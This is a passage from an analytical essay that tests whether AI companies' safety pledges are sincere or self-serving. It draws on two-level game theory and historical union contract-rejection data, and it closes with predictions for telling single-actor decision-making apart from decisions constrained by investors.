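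The charge of regulatory capture predates the September essay. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made it against Amodei's earlier proposal to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The piece compared such rules to letting the makers of original drugs design an approval process for generics that is too expensive for any generic to pass.

An article from The Conversation, reprinted as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, lists several ways in which a slowdown could help the leading companies. Each implies something about what they would do next:

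| Supposed benefit | What we should then see | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive rules hold back smaller rivals | Companies support rules they already meet and resist those that would hurt them most | Mixed. Amodei wants to require evaluators, which Anthropic already has, but also limits on using AI to build AI, which is central to its business plan |
| A voluntary slowdown puts off strict laws | Companies oppose binding rules | Mixed. Amodei asked for a binding law, though a milder one than the ban Bernie Sanders proposed |
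| Companies get relief from heavy spending | They commit to less computing power | Against. Anthropic's commitments grew after September |
| Safety provides an excuse for a plateau | New models improve little | Against. Anthropic told investors in November that AI might soon make its progress dramatically faster |

Even a sincere chief executive who needs investors' consent will make proposals that suit the company, and critics will have good reason to call them self-serving. Showing that Anthropic gains from a pledge therefore does not show whether the pledge is sincere.

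The explanations predict different behavior once a pledge starts to hurt the company. If Karpf is right, Amodei will drop or rewrite the pledge. If Amodei is sincere but constrained, he will try to persuade or compensate whoever objects, and will keep part of the pledge if that fails. A sincere leader who needed nobody's consent would keep the pledge and accept the loss.

Anthropic's November delay fits more than one of these explanations. Karpf could say that Anthropic had again put off safety until after the sale, while a two-level theorist could say that Amodei waited until investors could no longer withhold the money. His next decisions will be more informative, because a leader whom investors had been holding back should now be willing to accept larger losses alone than he was in September. The six-week delay is slight evidence that Amodei is such a leader, but the shares rose on the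 news, so he may not have had to choose between safety and the share price.

### Union contracts as a closer precedent

Putnam took much of his theory from labour relations. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie divided bargaining between unions and employers into four processes, which Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, explain:

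- *distributive bargaining*, in which the sides compete over how to divide something
- *integrative bargaining*, in which they cooperate to find gains for both
- *attitudinal structuring*, or managing the relationship between them
- *intraorganizational bargaining*, in which each side negotiates within itself

Walton and McKersie's fourth process, bargaining within each organization, became Putnam's internal level. They observed that an organization's members usually disagree about its aims, which aims matter most, and the least it should accept. A union negotiator may face a *boundary conflict*, in which the members expect more than the employer will give. In a *factional conflict*, the members want different things, as when young workers want cash and older ones want pensions. These conflicts correspond to Putnam's homogeneous and heterogeneous issues.

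Walton and McKersie's book already included a chapter that applied the theory to international relations and civil rights, according to *The Evolution of the Behavioral Theory in the Workplace*. The theory was about companies and unions before Putnam applied it to governments, so applying it to AI companies is a smaller step than the comparison with treaties suggests.

Union members also resemble AI researchers more than senators do, because they can refuse a deal by withholding their work. Unlike AI companies, unions have left a record of thousands of refusals. Simkin (1967) analysed this record in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* while head of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, an American agency that helps to settle labour disputes. Among cases in which a mediator joined the talks, members rejected at least one deal in 8.7 per cent in the year to June 1964 and in 14.2 per cent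 three years later.

These were the most difficult negotiations. Simkin was certain that the rate for all union contracts was much lower, though he had no figures for it. About 250 mediators gave their opinions on the causes of some 1,520 rejections, often naming more than one:

| Cause | Share of rejections (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Comparison with agreements reached elsewhere | 28 |
| Politics within the union | 20 |
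| Dissatisfied skilled workers | 20 |
| Leaders had not understood what members felt | 19 |
| Other dissatisfied groups | 16 |
| Members' reaction to earlier company policies | 12 |
| Leaders had promised too much | 11 |

Wages were an issue in 84 per cent of the rejections. The mediators thought that faults in how the union ran the vote were the main cause in only 12 per cent.

Iida's explanation, that negotiators fail because they lack information about their own side, fits the cases in which leaders misjudged their members, but these are only a fifth of the total. In many others, members compared their deal with somebody else's, or opposed it because a rival faction had negotiated it. Company A's investors might similarly reject a pause they could afford because another developer had promised a shorter one.

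Even a counted vote does not always show whether a leader wanted the deal. The mediators believed that in almost 30 per cent of cases union leaders had not really recommended their own agreement, although Simkin doubted the figure was that high. The mediators also judged a quarter of the rejections to be tactical. In rare cases, union leaders and managers secretly designed a deal for the members to reject before serious bargaining began.

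Members who rejected a deal often got a better one. After allowing for doubtful cases, Simkin estimated that about half of the rejections won members at least another cent an hour, and 62 per cent occurred in disputes without a strike. This supports Humphreys's point that people may refuse an acceptable offer because they expect a better one. Managers who feared a rejection sometimes held back part of what they could offer, and a rival that doubts company A's backers will approve a deal might do the same.

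Union members still reject deals. In 2025, 71 per cent of voting flight attendants at United Airlines rejected a contract with cumulative raises of up to 45.6 per cent over five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Air Flight Attendants Reject Higher-Paying Contract* (2025). Boeing's factory workers rejected an offer with 94 per cent of the vote in September 2024 and an improved one with 64 per cent that October (Bloomberg's *Boeing CEO’s Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback* (2024)). Over 65 per cent of voting train crew at the railway CPKC rejected a contract in May 2026, and their union, BLET (2026), pointed to worries about the contract's hourly wage structure. The press reports such votes because they failed, so these examples don't show how common rejection is now.

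Air Canada's flight attendants voted 99.1 per cent against the airline's wage offer in September 2025. According to Global News, the two sides had already agreed to send the wage terms to mediation if members rejected the offer. Labor Notes' *Air Canada Flight Attendants Overwhelmingly Reject Wage Proposal* (2025) adds that this was not a typical vote on a full agreement. The flight attendants had little to lose by refusing, so they were hard to satisfy, as Putnam would expect.

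The American railway dispute of 2022 is closest to the invented company A, where any ratifier can block a pledge. All 12 unions had to approve their contracts to prevent a strike, and a lack of paid sick leave was a main complaint (Fortune (2022)). Four unions voted no, one of them with almost 51 per cent against (RFD-TV). Congress then imposed the deal, much as a law on pacing could override investors who had refused a voluntary pause.

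Refusals should be rarer at AI companies than in unions, because a union member can vote no in secret and usually keep working, while a researcher who wants to block a pledge may have to resign. Union members also elect their leaders, and a union needs the employer to survive, whereas an AI company may gain if its rival collapses. It would therefore be a mistake to forecast that one AI pledge in seven will fail.

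### Four predictions that would separate the accounts

In the single-actor account, a company does what its chief executive or controlling owner wants, given what rivals are doing. In the two-level account, backers can stop that person. The accounts differ most clearly on when companies break pledges. If companies are single actors, they should break pledges after a rival's move, new information about the danger, or a leader's change of mind. If backers matter, companies should sometimes break them after a funding round, a large computing bill or a threat by researchers to leave instead. A joint pause would decide between the accounts if one company left early while evaluators confirmed that its rivals were complying, and dated records showed that a backer had refused to support the pause before the chief executive gave way.

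OpenAI may provide a second test if it lists its shares while Altman remains in charge. If the new shareholders have effective votes or OpenAI still needs their money, the two-level account predicts that its pledges will become shorter or more conditional. The single-actor account predicts no change beyond what competition causes at every developer. Comparing OpenAI's pledges in the year before the listing and the year after with Anthropic's over the same period would help to decide between the two accounts.

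A change of chief executive would reverse that experiment. Suppose a company's investors have limited it to a three-month joint pause, and it appoints a chief executive who has publicly argued for six months. If the company acts as a single actor, it will now offer rivals six months. If the investors are the constraint, the new chief executive still cannot deliver more than about three until they change their minds or lose their power. The terms of the next pledge, and whether the company carries them out, would show which account was right.

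The fourth difference concerns what rivals offer in return for a pause. Putnam thought a "crucial test" between theories that treat each side as a single actor and theories that include its internal groups was how often negotiators aim concessions at particular groups on the other side. Suppose B can offer A either $3 billion worth of cheap computing power or $1 billion for safety research that an indispensable team at A demands. If A acts as one, B should offer the computing power. If the team can block the deal, B should offer the research money. The final terms would show which kind of theory was right, provided that somebody had named the team as a ratifier before the talks began.
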